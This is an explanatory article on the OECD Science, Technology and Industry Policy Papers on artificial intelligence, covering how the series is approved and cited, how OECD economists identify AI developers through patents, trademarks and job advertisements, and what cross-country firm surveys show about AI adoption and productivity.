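# The OECD Science, Technology and Industry Policy Papers on artificial intelligence

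## What the series is, who writes it and how often it is cited

The OECD Science, Technology and Industry Policy Papers are a numbered series of reports on innovation, industry and technology policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental economic organisation based in Paris, began the series in 2013. The OECD has 38 member countries and was founded in 1961 to stimulate economic progress and world trade, according to the profile in Altmetric's *OECD Economics Department Working Papers*.

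Most of the papers come from the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, part of the OECD's permanent staff. The directorate collects statistics on research and industry, compares how governments support them, and serves the committees in which those governments meet. The committees have specialised working parties. One brings together national experts on science and technology indicators, and others deal with innovation policy, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and the analysis of industry.

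AI is a small part of this output. Of the 193 papers in the series by June 2026, four have AI in the title: No. 79 (2019), Nos. 120 and 121 (both 2021) and No. 187 (2025). Twelve of the series' titles listed in RePEc (Research Papers in Economics, an online index of the economics literature) mention steel, and eleven mention ships or shipbuilding. A few more papers relate to AI without having it in the title, including two on robots and two on semiconductors.

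### From staff draft to publication

A policy paper starts as work that a committee has included in its two-year programme. No. 190, on business and mission-oriented innovation policy, is typical. McIvor drafted it under a supervisor in the directorate's Science and Technology Policy Division. The work was overseen by the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy and drew on interviews, written input and a workshop.

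The draft then goes to member governments' delegates to the committee. Delegates and an advisory board gave several rounds of oral and written comments on the OECD's *Agenda for Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies* (2024), No. 164 in the series. Delegates can find the text on an internal platform, O.N.E, under a reference code. The code for No. 164 dates from 2023 and the committee approved the paper on 16 April 2024, so the document had probably been registered with the committee for some months by then.

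Next the committee "approves and declassifies" the paper, which makes public a document that had been for delegates. It can do so at a meeting or by written procedure (correspondence). The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, then prepares the text for publication. Some papers need the consent of more than one committee. Both the Digital Policy Committee and the Committee on Industry, Innovation and Entrepreneurship approved No. 188, on chip plants, according to its legal notice (OECD, 2025).

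The OECD also runs an older series with a similar name, the OECD Science, Technology and Industry Working Papers, which has a different legal notice. *Demand for AI skills in jobs* (Squicciarini and Nachtigall, 2021) opens with a warning not to report working papers as the official views of the OECD or its members, because the opinions are the authors' own and the results are preliminary or still in progress. Policy Papers Nos. 164 and 188 have no such warning about the papers themselves. No. 188 uses a similar phrase only in its licence terms, which require anyone who adapts the paper to state that the adaptation does not give official views.

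The difference between policy papers and working papers is limited, because governments see working papers too. Squicciarini and Nachtigall thank delegates to the industry committee and its working party for their comments, their paper has its own O.N.E code, and the German labour ministry supported the programme to which it belongs. A policy paper also has a committee's formal consent to publication. This consent does not mean that 38 governments agree with every finding, and the notices contain no such declaration. It does give a policy paper more standing in a ministry than a working paper has. It also gives governments a chance to object before release, which matters when a paper deals with their own subsidies or strategies.

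### Three series, and where the AI work went

In 2023 the OECD launched a third series, the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, which covers AI work from across the organisation, including work by its education, employment, finance and health staff. The OECD says the series contains both policy papers and working papers, so a reader has to check a text's legal notice to find out which it is. From here on, the three series are called the policy series, the working-paper series and the AI Papers.

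| | Policy series | Working-paper series | AI Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2013 | 1990s | 2023 |
| Numbering | Continuous | By year (for example 2021/03) | Continuous |
| Size | 193 papers by June 2026 | 231 papers by October 2024 | 57 papers by May 2026 |
| Purpose | Analysis and advice for policy makers | Research in progress, published for discussion | AI work from any part of the OECD |
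| Approval | Committee approval recorded in Nos. 164 and 188 | Authors' own views | Mixed |

All three series have grown since those counts. The OECD's web page for No. 120, *The human capital behind AI*, lists three newer papers in the policy series, two dated 17 November 2026 and one dated 19 November, which would bring the total to 196. The count of four AI titles covers only Nos. 1 to 193. The working-paper series had reached 2026/06 in the RePEc catalogue, while the OECD count of 231 papers is two years old. The OECD was still adding to the AI Papers in October 2026, when it published the proceedings of a Madrid conference on AI in healthcare.

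AI is scarce in the policy series because the OECD now has a separate series for it. From the start of 2023 to June 2026, the OECD published 56 policy papers, only one of which (No. 187) names AI in its title. Over almost the same period it published 57 AI Papers, including work that might once have gone into the policy series. The policy series alone therefore gives the false impression that the OECD's interest in AI faded after 2021.

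Even before 2023, papers on the same subject could appear in either the policy or the working-paper series. In 2021 the directorate published two studies of the AI skills that employers ask for in online job advertisements, one as working paper 2021/03 and the other as policy paper No. 120. Both used data from Burning Glass Technologies, and Mariagrazia Squicciarini was an author of both.

The OECD has distinguished policy papers from working papers mainly by their readers. In the third edition of its *Style Guide*, the OECD (2015) calls both "important vehicles" for disseminating research findings, but its chart of publications places policy papers beside policy briefs, and working papers beside journals and specialist monographs.

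### The authors

A fairly small number of economists and policy analysts account for the AI work in these series, and they fall into three loose groups.

Squicciarini, Hélène Dernis and Lea Samek worked on measuring AI, which means finding traces of it in patents, trademarks and job advertisements. Squicciarini has nine papers in the policy series, including Nos. 120 and 121. Flavio Calvino and Chiara Criscuolo study how firms start, grow, fall behind and take up new technology. Criscuolo has thirteen policy papers, beginning with No. 1. Caroline Paunov and Sandra Planes-Satorra write on innovation policy. Paunov has twenty papers in the series, more than anyone else in the catalogue, and wrote No. 79 with Planes-Satorra and Greta Ravelli. The OECD (2025) still listed Paunov and Planes-Satorra as directorate staff in the credits of its *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025*.

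The groups overlap, and several of these people continued their AI research in the new series. According to the RePEc list of AI Papers, Calvino, Criscuolo, Dernis and Samek wrote No. 6, on the technologies at the core of AI. Calvino, Dernis, Samek and Antonio Ughi wrote No. 30, on how AI-intensive different sectors are. Paunov co-wrote No. 35, on AI skills in Canada.

The RePEc catalogue does not name the people who wrote the recent policy papers. It lists all thirty papers from No. 164 (April 2024) to No. 193 under "OECD" alone. Of the first 163 papers, it lists 108 under named people, 54 under the OECD alone and one under the OECD and the association Science Europe.

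The OECD usually names a paper's writers inside it. Jessica Ambler, Carolina Resende Haddad and Michael Keenan drafted No. 164, according to its acknowledgements, but the OECD asks readers to cite the OECD as the author. Kleinhans and Jha, both directorate staff, wrote No. 188, *The chip landscape*, but a search for either name in the catalogue's author field would miss it.

The OECD has long used corporate authorship. In a draft of its publishing policy, the OECD (2009) declared all its publications the organisation's intellectual property and referred to a system of "limited recognition of individual authorship" for some of them. That draft predates the 2024 change in the policy series by fifteen years and does not explain it. The change did not extend to the whole organisation, since the RePEc catalogue lists personal authors for AI Papers as recent as Nos. 55 and 57, both from 2026.

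### How often other economists cite the series

Up to the end of 2025, RePEc had indexed 188 papers from the policy series and 1,019 citations to them, or between five and six per paper. The average is misleading because a few early papers account for much of the total. The seventeen papers from 2013 and 2014 have 435 citations, of which 179 are to one 2014 study of employment growth in 18 countries by Criscuolo, Peter Gal and Carlo Menon. None of the ten most cited papers is about AI.

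For recent work the usual yardstick is the two-year impact factor. To compute it for 2025, one takes the papers that the series published in the two preceding years and divides the citations they received during 2025 by their number. The series published 26 papers in 2023 and 8 in 2024, and together they received 11 citations:

11 ÷ (26 + 8) = 0.32

The average for all series in the index was 0.65, about twice the figure for this series. The base is so small that another eleven citations would have brought the series level with the average, so the longer record is more informative. The factor peaked at 2.53 in 2016, four times that year's average, and first dropped below the average in 2019. It was slightly above average again in 2023 and 2024, then fell below it in 2025. Over a five-year window, the 2025 figure is 0.47, from 40 citations to 86 papers.

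The index records one citation to the eight papers from 2024 and none to the seventeen from 2025, so at least ten of the eleven citations in the calculation went to papers from 2023. The low counts must be partly due to time, since an economist who reads a paper in 2025 may not publish anything that cites it until 2027. Citations also fell at the same time as personal authors disappeared from the catalogue and AI research moved to another series. Either change could have reduced citations, but the counts are too small to separate these causes.

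A more basic limit is that RePEc is an index of economics and takes its citation counts from the reference lists of the papers it can reach. These normally exclude national AI strategies, ministries' impact assessments and parliamentary reports, as well as much of the literature in computer science and law. Yet the OECD writes policy papers primarily for officials, who may also use a paper without citing it, because delegates read the text and comment on it before publication. A low impact factor is therefore decent evidence that academic economists make little use of the recent papers, but very weak evidence about whether governments use them.

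### Where to find the papers

Until mid-2024, reading much of the OECD's output required a subscription to a separate platform, OECD iLibrary. Seven University of California campuses subscribed, according to the California Digital Library. On 1 July 2024 the OECD made all its data and publications free to read. It kept iLibrary open until the end of that year, then moved the content to oecd.org. According to the OECD (2024), the archive on the redesigned site held almost 30,000 items.

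The terms of reuse also became looser. No. 164, from April 2024, refers readers to the OECD's general terms and conditions. No. 188, from late 2025, has a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, translate or adapt the text if they credit the OECD and mark any changes.

On the new site, readers can filter search results by publication type, date, policy area and country, and sort them by date instead of relevance, according to the University of Aberdeen's *OECDiLibrary* guide. For the policy series, it is often quicker to start from the RePEc list, which is in numerical order. A paper's record there, such as the one for No. 192, OECD (2026), includes a permanent identifier (DOI) that leads to the free full text. For papers from No. 164 onwards, the title or number is a better search term than an author's name.

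## How the papers identify AI developers and AI skills

To count AI developers, the firms and institutions that create AI technology or sell AI products, OECD economists search the texts and code that these organisations produce. They do this because official statistics sort firms by their main product, and the usual industry codes include none for AI. A company that trains language models may appear under software or research, and a carmaker with hundreds of machine-learning engineers appears under car manufacturing. Patent classes have a similar gap. The closest one, G06N, covers neural networks (programs that learn from examples through layers of simple linked units) and some other computing models, but an invention that uses AI to read X-rays may be in a class for medical imaging.

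### The keyword list

Most of these searches go back to working paper 2020/05, *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence*, which the OECD wrote with the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. In it, Baruffaldi, van Beuzekom and colleagues (2020) looked for AI in scientific publications, open-source software and patents.

For publications, the research team extracted a first set of keywords from articles that Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, already classifies as AI. They used text mining to extend and refine the set, then asked experts to check it. According to *Artificial intelligence companies, goods and services* (Nakazato and Squicciarini, 2021), the team considered how often a word appears in specialised AI journals and which words tend to appear together, and some of the experts came from patent offices. The group also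 agreed that a document needs at least two keywords to count as AI-related, because many of the terms have other uses. For example, a biologist can write about a neural network in a mouse's brain.

For software, the team used contribution records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They combined these with papers from leading AI conferences to find a core set of AI projects, then trained a machine-learning program on that set to find others on the rest of the site. The OECD's online AI observatory now uses a simpler method, described on its page *GitHub data*. GitHub sends it a list of public projects that have any of 439 topic labels, or the labels "machine learning", "deep learning" or "artificial intelligence", and updates the list every quarter. This method is easier to maintain, but it depends on programmers labelling their own projects.

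For patents, the team searched abstracts for AI terms and also looked at patents that refer to AI papers.

Scientific publications, open-source software and patents all showed fast growth in AI. *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that AI publications rose by about 10% a year until 2015 and by 23% a year after that, reaching 2.2% of all scientific publications in 2018. From 2014, the number of AI software projects grew about three times as much as the rest of open-source software. AI inventions made up 2.3% of all inventions in 2017, counting only those whose owners sought protection in at least two patent offices, including one of the world's five largest.

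China's apparent position in AI depends heavily on whether one counts papers or patents. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 28% of AI papers in 2016-18, but inventors in China accounted for only about 13% of AI patents in the mid-2010s.

### How strict the rule should be

The two-keyword rule has a very large effect on the totals. Nakazato and Squicciarini tested it on trademarks, the names and signs that firms register for their products. They searched the description of goods and services in each registration, using the combined keyword lists of the OECD, the Japanese and British patent offices, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Only 15 keywords were on all four lists, while 297 were on just one. The researchers then counted trademarks registered in the European Union, Japan and the United States in 2009-18 under seven rules.

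| A trademark counts as AI if its description has at least | Trademarks |
|---|---|
| One keyword from any list | 101,472 |
| Two keywords from any list | 18,581 |
| Three keywords from any list | 6,403 |
| One keyword that is on two or more lists | 18,349 |
| Two keywords that are on two or more lists | 3,424 |
| One keyword that is on all four lists | 10,921 |
| Two keywords that are on all four lists | 1,988 |

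The loosest rule for identifying AI trademarks gives 51 times as many as the strictest. After reading a random sample of the trademark descriptions, Nakazato and Squicciarini chose a rule that uses 105 keywords and gives 3,424 AI trademarks. By this count, AI trademarks rose from 12 in 2009 to 158 in 2015 and 1,688 in 2018, though the 2018 data were still incomplete.

Some odd cases meet even this fairly strict rule. Nvidia, the American chip designer, has the most trademarks with 87, followed by Huawei with 51 and Baidu with 42. But Plenty Unlimited, which grows vegetables indoors, has 20, including "Plenty Farms" and "Loving produce from seed to smile". Google also has 20. Plenty may well use AI to run its farms, but it probably wasn't as important an AI developer as Google.

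Firms have reason to describe a trademark broadly, since the description sets the limits of their protection, and mentioning AI may help with marketing. The AI trademarks in the study cover a wider range of products than trademarks in general. A longer description is more likely to include two keywords, so the method probably favours firms that write long descriptions. Counting registrations also distorts the totals. For example, eight of Nvidia's marks are registered at all three offices, so each is counted three times.

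### Who develops AI

*Who develops AI-related innovations, goods and services?* (Dernis, Moussiegt and colleagues, 2021, No. 121 in the policy series) combines patents and trademarks with company records. A patent names its applicant but does not give the applicant's size, age or industry. To find these, an analyst has to standardise the spelling of the company's name, find the company in a business database and attach its details to the patent. The analyst must also decide whether to attribute a patent to the subsidiary that filed it or to the parent. This choice determines whether a patent filed by the German subsidiary of an American firm counts towards Germany or the United States.

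Dernis and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and limit it to organisations active on large international markets. They found that AI development was strongly concentrated in a few countries, sectors and organisations. The developers were mainly start-ups or large established firms. Most were in the United States, Japan, Korea or China, with fewer in Europe, and a majority worked in information and communication technology (ICT). Many also held patents or trademarks specific to their own sector, which suggests that firms often build AI into existing products.

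An earlier report by Dernis and others (2019) examined where AI inventors were located, covering the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research and development. According to its figures, as quoted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), a think tank in Washington, inventors in Japan accounted for 43% of international AI patents in 2014-16, those in the United States for 20%, and those in the European Union, China and Korea for about 10% each.

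*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) gives a very different ranking. It links AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023 to Orbis, a commercial database of companies. Applicants in China hold 220,463 of them, against 80,371 for the United States, 38,054 for South Korea, 36,436 for Japan and 16,689 for the whole European Union. The ranking changed partly because Chinese patenting grew fast and partly because the studies count different patents. The 2019 figures cover international patents by large companies, whereas the newer ones include patents granted in a single country, and Chinese applicants file many of these. The United States still leads in how often later patents cite its inventions.

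In the newer data, multinationals make up 23% of the firms with AI patents but hold 56% of the patents, or about 20 each, while purely national firms hold fewer than five each. Universities and other education bodies make up less than 3% of applicants but hold more than 18% of the patents. The matching is incomplete because about 17% of the AI patents have no applicant information in Orbis.

Patent counts miss much of AI development because developers often keep their training methods secret or publish their code without patenting it. A count can therefore understate the work of even a leading developer. Patent data also lag, since applications are typically published 18 months after filing (WIPO, 2026).

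The definition of an AI patent remains the largest source of uncertainty. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) applied four definitions to American patents from 1990 to 2019. About 732,000 patents met at least one definition, but only 54,000 met the narrow one based on keywords. A figure for AI's share of patents therefore means little without the definition used. Comparisons between countries are safer if they all use the same definition, though they may still be skewed if one country specialises in a field that the definition leaves out.

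The OECD has since changed its method. Its AI Paper No. 6 combined keywords with technology classes to find AI patents protected in the United States in 2000-18. *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) does the same with an easily updated list that patent examiners from Australia and France helped to check. Combining the two makes sense because patent classes lag behind new technology and keywords tend to let in false positives. The update was overdue, since the 105 keywords in the trademark study include neither "transformer", the design behind most current language models, nor "large language model".

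### Patents for labour-saving robots

Patent texts can also indicate what an invention is for. In No. 124, *Labour-saving technologies and employment levels* (2022), Squicciarini and Jacopo Staccioli searched European robot patents for inventions explicitly intended to save labour, and identified the occupations these were most likely to affect. In a preliminary analysis, they found no appreciable negative effect on employment shares in OECD countries over the previous decade.

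The weak effects are only partly reassuring. A patent shows that an inventor hoped to save labour, but factories may never have bought the machine. The effects could be weak because robots do not displace workers, or because few of the patented robots were in use.

### AI skills in job advertisements

Job advertisements can reveal firms that work with AI but have no patents or trademarks. *The human capital behind AI* (No. 120), by Samek, Squicciarini and Cammeraat, uses them to study the United States and the United Kingdom. Burning Glass collected the vacancies from online job platforms and employers' websites.

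In conference slides for the OECD, Samek defines an AI job as one whose advertisement lists at least two AI skills that belong to different concepts or methods. The skills come from the keywords of Baruffaldi and colleagues and from a list of AI software that experts at the British business ministry had checked. By this definition, the number of AI jobs advertised in the United Kingdom rose from 3,647 in 2012 to 27,704 in 2018, even though December 2018 is missing from the data. About 83% of the 2018 jobs were for professionals, such as engineers and analysts.

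To see which skills go together, the team drew a network in which each skill is a point and a line joins two skills if their correlation is above 0.1. The slides do not spell out the formula, but for skills that an advertisement either includes or omits, the ordinary correlation is:

r = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) ÷ √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of advertisements that ask for skill A and skill B, and p_AB is the share that asks for both. Suppose each skill appears in 100 of 1,000 advertisements. By chance alone, both would appear together in 10. The correlation reaches 0.1 when they appear together in 19. A line in the network therefore means that two skills appear together clearly more often than by chance, but the link can still be fairly loose.

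The American network for 2017-19 centres on neural networks. Around them are groups of skills for developing AI methods, applying AI and robotics, and a group of supporting programming skills. A wider network of the 50 skills that appear most often in AI jobs centres on the programming language Python and the database query language SQL. Samek and her co-authors conclude that Python and machine learning are "must-haves" for working with AI.

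Between 2013-15 and 2017-19, skills for developing AI and skills for applying it became more closely linked, mostly through neural networks, and socio-emotional skills became more important. The closer link suggests that employers increasingly wanted people who could both build AI systems and apply them. The main results hold in both countries, with differences between occupations and industries.

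Another explanation is that advertisements became longer. In 2012 no advertisement in the four countries that Squicciarini and Nachtigall studied asked for more than nine AI skills, but by 2015 some in every country asked for ten or more. If some employers began to list every technique they could think of, more skills would appear together even if the work stayed the same. Employers also ask for communication and teamwork in all kinds of jobs, so showing that AI work in particular requires them would take a comparison with similar jobs outside AI.

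The growth in AI jobs also started from a very low level. *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues, 2023, AI Paper No. 2) found that AI jobs made up less than 1% of online vacancies between 2019 and 2022. Most were in ICT and professional services. About 34% of the AI vacancies listed skills in the machine-learning group and 14% listed skills in neural networks, according to data from Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass. In the United States, the firms with the most AI vacancies were more likely than others to want technical expertise together with leadership and problem-solving.

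The figure of less than 1% is still useful evidence that AI specialists did not dominate the labour market by 2022. It is too old to describe demand in 2026, because the data end just as generative AI was reaching a wide public. It also leaves out people who use AI tools in jobs that do not require two AI skills, and they probably now far outnumber the specialists.

A job advertisement lists only the skills an employer wants. The employer may hire someone who lacks many of them, or hire no one. Firms that train their existing staff or recruit through personal contacts do not appear in the data, and online advertisements cover some occupations, such as farm work, poorly.

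### Three invented firms

The choice of data determines which firms count. For example, a carmaker might have a patent for a neural network that recognises objects on the road, but no AI trademark, and hire its engineers through a university. A start-up might sell appointment software under a trademark whose description mentions "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but rent the AI model from another company. A bank might have no AI patents or trademarks, but advertise for fraud-detection staff who know machine learning and natural language processing.

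| Invented firm | Patent count | Trademark count | Job-advertisement count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up | No | Yes | No |
| Bank | No | No | Yes |

A study like No. 121, which uses patents and trademarks, could count the carmaker and the start-up as AI developers, even though the start-up has developed no AI model. It would miss the bank, whose staff may build the most advanced system of the three. A study like No. 120 would find only the bank. If the carmaker's abstract mentioned a "neural network" and no other keyword, the two-keyword rule would exclude the carmaker too.

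All three measures would miss a fourth firm that buys an AI product and has its ordinary staff use it. By the 2020s, businesses usually adopted AI this way, and measuring it requires a survey of firms.

### Who has used this work

The keyword study, a working paper by Baruffaldi and colleagues, has been cited more often than any of the policy papers built on it. It had 25 citations in December 2025, while RePEc lists 11 for No. 120 and 8 for No. 124. No. 121 has one, from Alessandro Sterlacchini's 2022 study of AI patents and employment at the companies that spend the most on research.

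Other researchers mainly took up the question of how to find AI in patents. Giczy, Pairolero and Toole, economists at the United States patent office who built their own dataset of AI patents, cite *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* in a 2022 article. Papers from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, also cite it, as does a 2025 study of AI patents and the British economy from the Institute for Fiscal Studies. ITIF (2020), in Washington, published the growth rates for AI publications as one of its facts of the week.

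The papers that cite No. 120 are more varied. They cover job advertisements in Poland, the pay for different skills, and AI research that the US Department of Defense funds in small firms. Three works cite both No. 120 and the keyword study, including an article by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) on AI innovation and labour's share of income in European regions.

The clearest official use is by the OECD itself. Borgonovi and colleagues wrote AI Paper No. 2 to support the OECD *Skills Outlook 2023*, which refers readers to it for the full analysis. The skills chapter of the OECD *Digital Economy Outlook 2024* cites Samek and Squicciarini, most probably for No. 120, in its discussion of creativity, initiative and the ability to learn. The findings have therefore reached governments at least through these flagship reports, which officials are more likely to read than a technical paper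 on keywords. This does not show that any government changed its training or research policy as a result.

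## How the papers measure the use of AI by firms

An AI adopter is a firm that uses AI in its business, whether or not it develops any. A supermarket chain that buys software to forecast bread sales is an adopter, while the company that wrote the software is a developer. The supermarket chain does not show up in counts of patents, trademarks or job advertisements, so researchers have to ask it whether it uses AI.

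*Identifying and characterising AI adopters* (Calvino, Samek and colleagues, 2022, working paper 2022/06) combines several sources to identify AI adopters in the United Kingdom without asking firms whether they use AI. It identifies three overlapping groups: firms that hold AI patents or trademarks, firms whose websites describe AI as their core business, and firms that advertise for AI staff. Many of these firms were in ICT or professional services, and many were in or near London. They tended to be larger and more productive than other firms, and the young ones hired AI workers more intensively.

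The study calls all these firms adopters, but Paper No. 121 would count a firm with an AI patent as a developer. A firm that only advertises for AI staff may be building a system for its own use. The study still leaves out the supermarket if it hires no AI specialists.

Two papers in the policy series dealt with the wider question of why new technology reaches some firms and not others. In No. 86, *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants* (2020), Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues found that the least productive firms catch up more slowly in industries that depend heavily on digital technology and skills. No. 126, *Closing the Italian digital gap* (2022), covered Italy, where firms that used big data analysis, 3D printing or internet-connected devices tended to be larger and have more skilled workers, according to the literature review by Calvino,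 Costa and Haerle (2026) in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*. The cross-country results on AI itself appeared in the working-paper series.

### One program, many confidential surveys

Most OECD countries have an official survey that asks firms which digital technologies they use. The answers are confidential, so the OECD cannot simply collect the records in Paris. Its economists use a "distributed microdata" method instead, which works as follows:

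1. OECD staff write one program for the statistics package Stata. For each firm it needs the number of workers, turnover, sector, year and a yes or no for each technology.
2. Someone with access to a country's survey runs the program. This is often the national statistical office, as in Italy and Canada. For Denmark it was an economist at Aarhus University, and OECD staff ran the French and Portuguese data themselves.
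3. The program cleans the data, groups firms by size, age and sector, and calculates the share of each group that uses AI. It also runs regressions, which compare users with non-users while holding other characteristics constant.
4. The OECD receives only the resulting tables and coefficients, with some cells left blank where they might identify a firm.
5. OECD staff check the results with the national experts and compare the countries.

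The calculations are the same for every country, but the survey questions differ. Japan's survey covered machine learning, which is only one part of AI. The German and Korean results are unweighted, so they describe the sampled firms rather than all firms in each country.

Calvino and Fontanelli first applied the method to AI in *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (working paper 2023/02). It covers Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Portugal and Switzerland, with data on AI use from 2016 to 2020. Working paper 2026/01, by Calvino, Costa and Haerle, adds Canada, Estonia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom and extends the data to 2023. It also covers big data analysis, connected devices, robots and 3D printing.

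### Which firms use AI

Firm size is the characteristic most consistently linked to AI use. Both studies compare firms of the same age and sector, with firms of 10 to 19 workers as the baseline. In the newer data, a firm with 250 or more workers is on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than one in the baseline group. The difference is 37 points in Belgium, 35 in the Netherlands and 22 in France, but only 6 in the United Kingdom and 5 in Korea.

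ICT firms have the highest rate of AI use in every country except Germany, where professional and scientific services are slightly ahead. Manufacturers use AI much less, though some may have machines with built-in AI without knowing it.

The evidence on age is weaker. Calvino and Fontanelli found that young firms use AI more "to some extent". After they accounted for size and sector, firms over ten years old were less likely to use it in Denmark, France and Korea, but more likely in Belgium and Japan. In the 2026 results, older firms' lower use of AI is statistically significant only in Denmark and Korea.

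In all nine countries with suitable data, firms that used more of the other digital technologies were more likely to use AI. Cloud computing, which gives a firm access to computing power without buying the hardware, is among the tools most often used alongside others. The likelihood of AI use also rises with the share of workers who have a degree. For each additional percentage point in that share, it is higher by 0.53 points in Denmark, 0.24 in the Netherlands and 0.15 in Portugal.

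### The productivity gap

To compare productivity, the economists estimate this equation separately for each country:

log(turnover per worker) = a + b × AI + size + age + sector + year + error

The variable AI equals 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient b measures the gap between users and non-users of similar size and age in the same sector. Calvino and colleagues read b directly as a percentage, a common approximation for small values, so Belgium's 0.31 becomes 31%. The exact figure is e^0.31 − 1, or about 36%.

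They then add complementary assets to the equation: ICT specialists, ICT training for other staff, fast broadband, and the share of other digital technologies that the firm uses. The table gives b before and after this step. An asterisk marks a gap so large that it would be unlikely to arise by chance (significance at the 5% level).

| Country | Years of AI data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
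| Belgium | 2020, 2022 | 0.310* | 0.201* |
| Portugal | 2020, 2022 | 0.197* | 0.074 |
| Canada | 2023 | 0.182* | 0.057 |
| Korea | 2017–19 | 0.176* | 0.016 |
| Estonia | 2022–23 | 0.173* | 0.064 |
| Netherlands | 2019–21 | 0.165* | 0.014 |
| Italy | 2020, 2022 | 0.159* | 0.070* |
| Denmark | 2016–18, 2020 | 0.115* | 0.024 |
| Japan | 2019, 2021 | 0.110 | −0.071 |
| Germany | 2018, 2020 | 0.079* | 0.029 |
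| France | 2020, 2022 | 0.077* | 0.004 |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| Israel | 2020 | 0.066 | −0.034 |
| Switzerland | 2018–20 | 0.038 | −0.025 |

AI users have a significant lead in ten of the fourteen countries before the adjustment, and in two after it. In France, adjusting for the share of other digital technologies alone reduces the gap from 0.077 to almost nothing. Users of big data analysis and robots keep their lead more often. Based on the same paper's coefficients and a looser 10% threshold, the lead remains significant in six of ten countries for big data analysis and in six of nine for robots.

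Calvino and Fontanelli had found similar results in nine countries. AI users were ahead in six of them, and accounting for complementary assets removed the lead in all but Belgium, where the coefficient fell from 0.338 to 0.262, and Denmark, where it fell from 0.087 to 0.059. The newer study is only partly an independent test of these results, because its Korean and Swiss coefficients come from the same years of data and are identical to the earlier ones.

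### Do productive firms choose AI, or does AI make them productive?

The shrinking gap suggests that the firms taking up AI were already digital and productive. This can create a gap even if AI has no effect. Suppose 100 highly digital firms have a turnover of €300,000 per worker and 100 other firms have €200,000, whether or not they use AI. If 40 of the digital firms and 5 of the others use it, the average is about €289,000 for AI users and €239,000 for non-users, a lead of 21%. Comparing users with non-users within each group would show no lead.

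This seems the best reading of the results, but they don't prove it. The surveys mostly record whether a firm uses AI in a given year, not when it started, and the sample of firms partly changes each time, so it is hard to follow a firm from before it adopted AI to after. The adjustment can also remove too much of AI's effect. If a firm buys cloud services to use AI, any benefit from them is partly a benefit of AI, but the equation attributes it to the firm's other technologies.

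The estimates also differ in precision. The Dutch estimate, 0.014, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which makes a large lead unlikely. The Portuguese interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.18, so a sizeable lead is still possible. For Denmark, data on ICT skills were available for only some years, and including them reduced the sample from 15,598 observations to 4,001. The Danish estimates with and without these data therefore describe partly different firms.

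Turnover per worker is also a rough measure of productivity, because a wholesaler can have high turnover but add little value to the goods it sells. With value added per worker instead, the gaps before adjustment were generally smaller, though they remained significant in the Netherlands and Portugal.

A survey taken soon after a firm adopts AI may also miss later gains in productivity. Some economists expect a "J-curve", in which productivity first falls while a firm reorganises and trains its staff, then rises. In a forthcoming Danish study that Calvino and colleagues summarise, Warzynski followed firms for two years and found that value added per worker grew 3.7% more among early AI adopters than among other firms. This comes closer to testing whether AI caused the growth, but the early adopters might have grown faster anyway.

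Firms that build their own AI may gain more than firms that buy it. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Calvino and Fontanelli mention early evidence of this, but only from France. The surveys end in 2023 and provide little information about generative AI.

The results weaken the case for subsidising firms just to buy AI. A subsidy would probably do little for a firm that lacks skilled staff and basic digital tools. Both studies recommend a mix of measures on skills, digital infrastructure and firms' digital capabilities. This fits the evidence, but neither study tests whether such measures work.

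### Adoption rates up to 2025

AI use has grown quickly since these surveys. According to the OECD (2026), 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The rate was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform cites OECD figures by sector of 57.3% in ICT, 36.8% in professional and scientific services and 19.1% in manufacturing.

The figures by firm size come from *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), which the International Council for Small Business wrote for a forum it held with the OECD.

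| Firm size | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% |

The gap in AI use between large and small firms widened by 11 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, as the ICSB stresses. It narrowed as a ratio, however, because large firms were 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023 and 3.0 times as likely in 2025.

The OECD's *Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026*, published in November, reports similar findings. Gibson (2026), in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, reports that large firms use AI at more than double the average rate for all firms. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Эксперты ОЭСР выявили зависимость внедрения ИИ от размера предприятий* (2026), gives the OECD's rates for 2025 as 20% of firms and over 52% of large ones. Tilo (2026), in *AI adoption matures,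 but still uneven in OECD firms*, reports that firms most commonly use AI to analyse text and generate language.

The European surveys generally cover only firms with at least ten workers, and most businesses are smaller than that, so "20% of firms" does not mean 20% of all businesses. If 20% of firms with at least ten workers used AI but only 10% of smaller firms did, and nine in ten businesses were in the smaller group, the rate for all businesses would be 11%. Korea's survey covers only firms with 50 or more full-time employees, except in some service industries.

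The wording of the question can also affect whether a firm reports using AI. The European questionnaire defines AI through a list of technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and gives examples from chatbots to warehouse robots. The German one describes AI as a method that lets computers solve problems on their own. A manager whose accounting software sorts invoices with machine learning might answer yes to one and no to the other.

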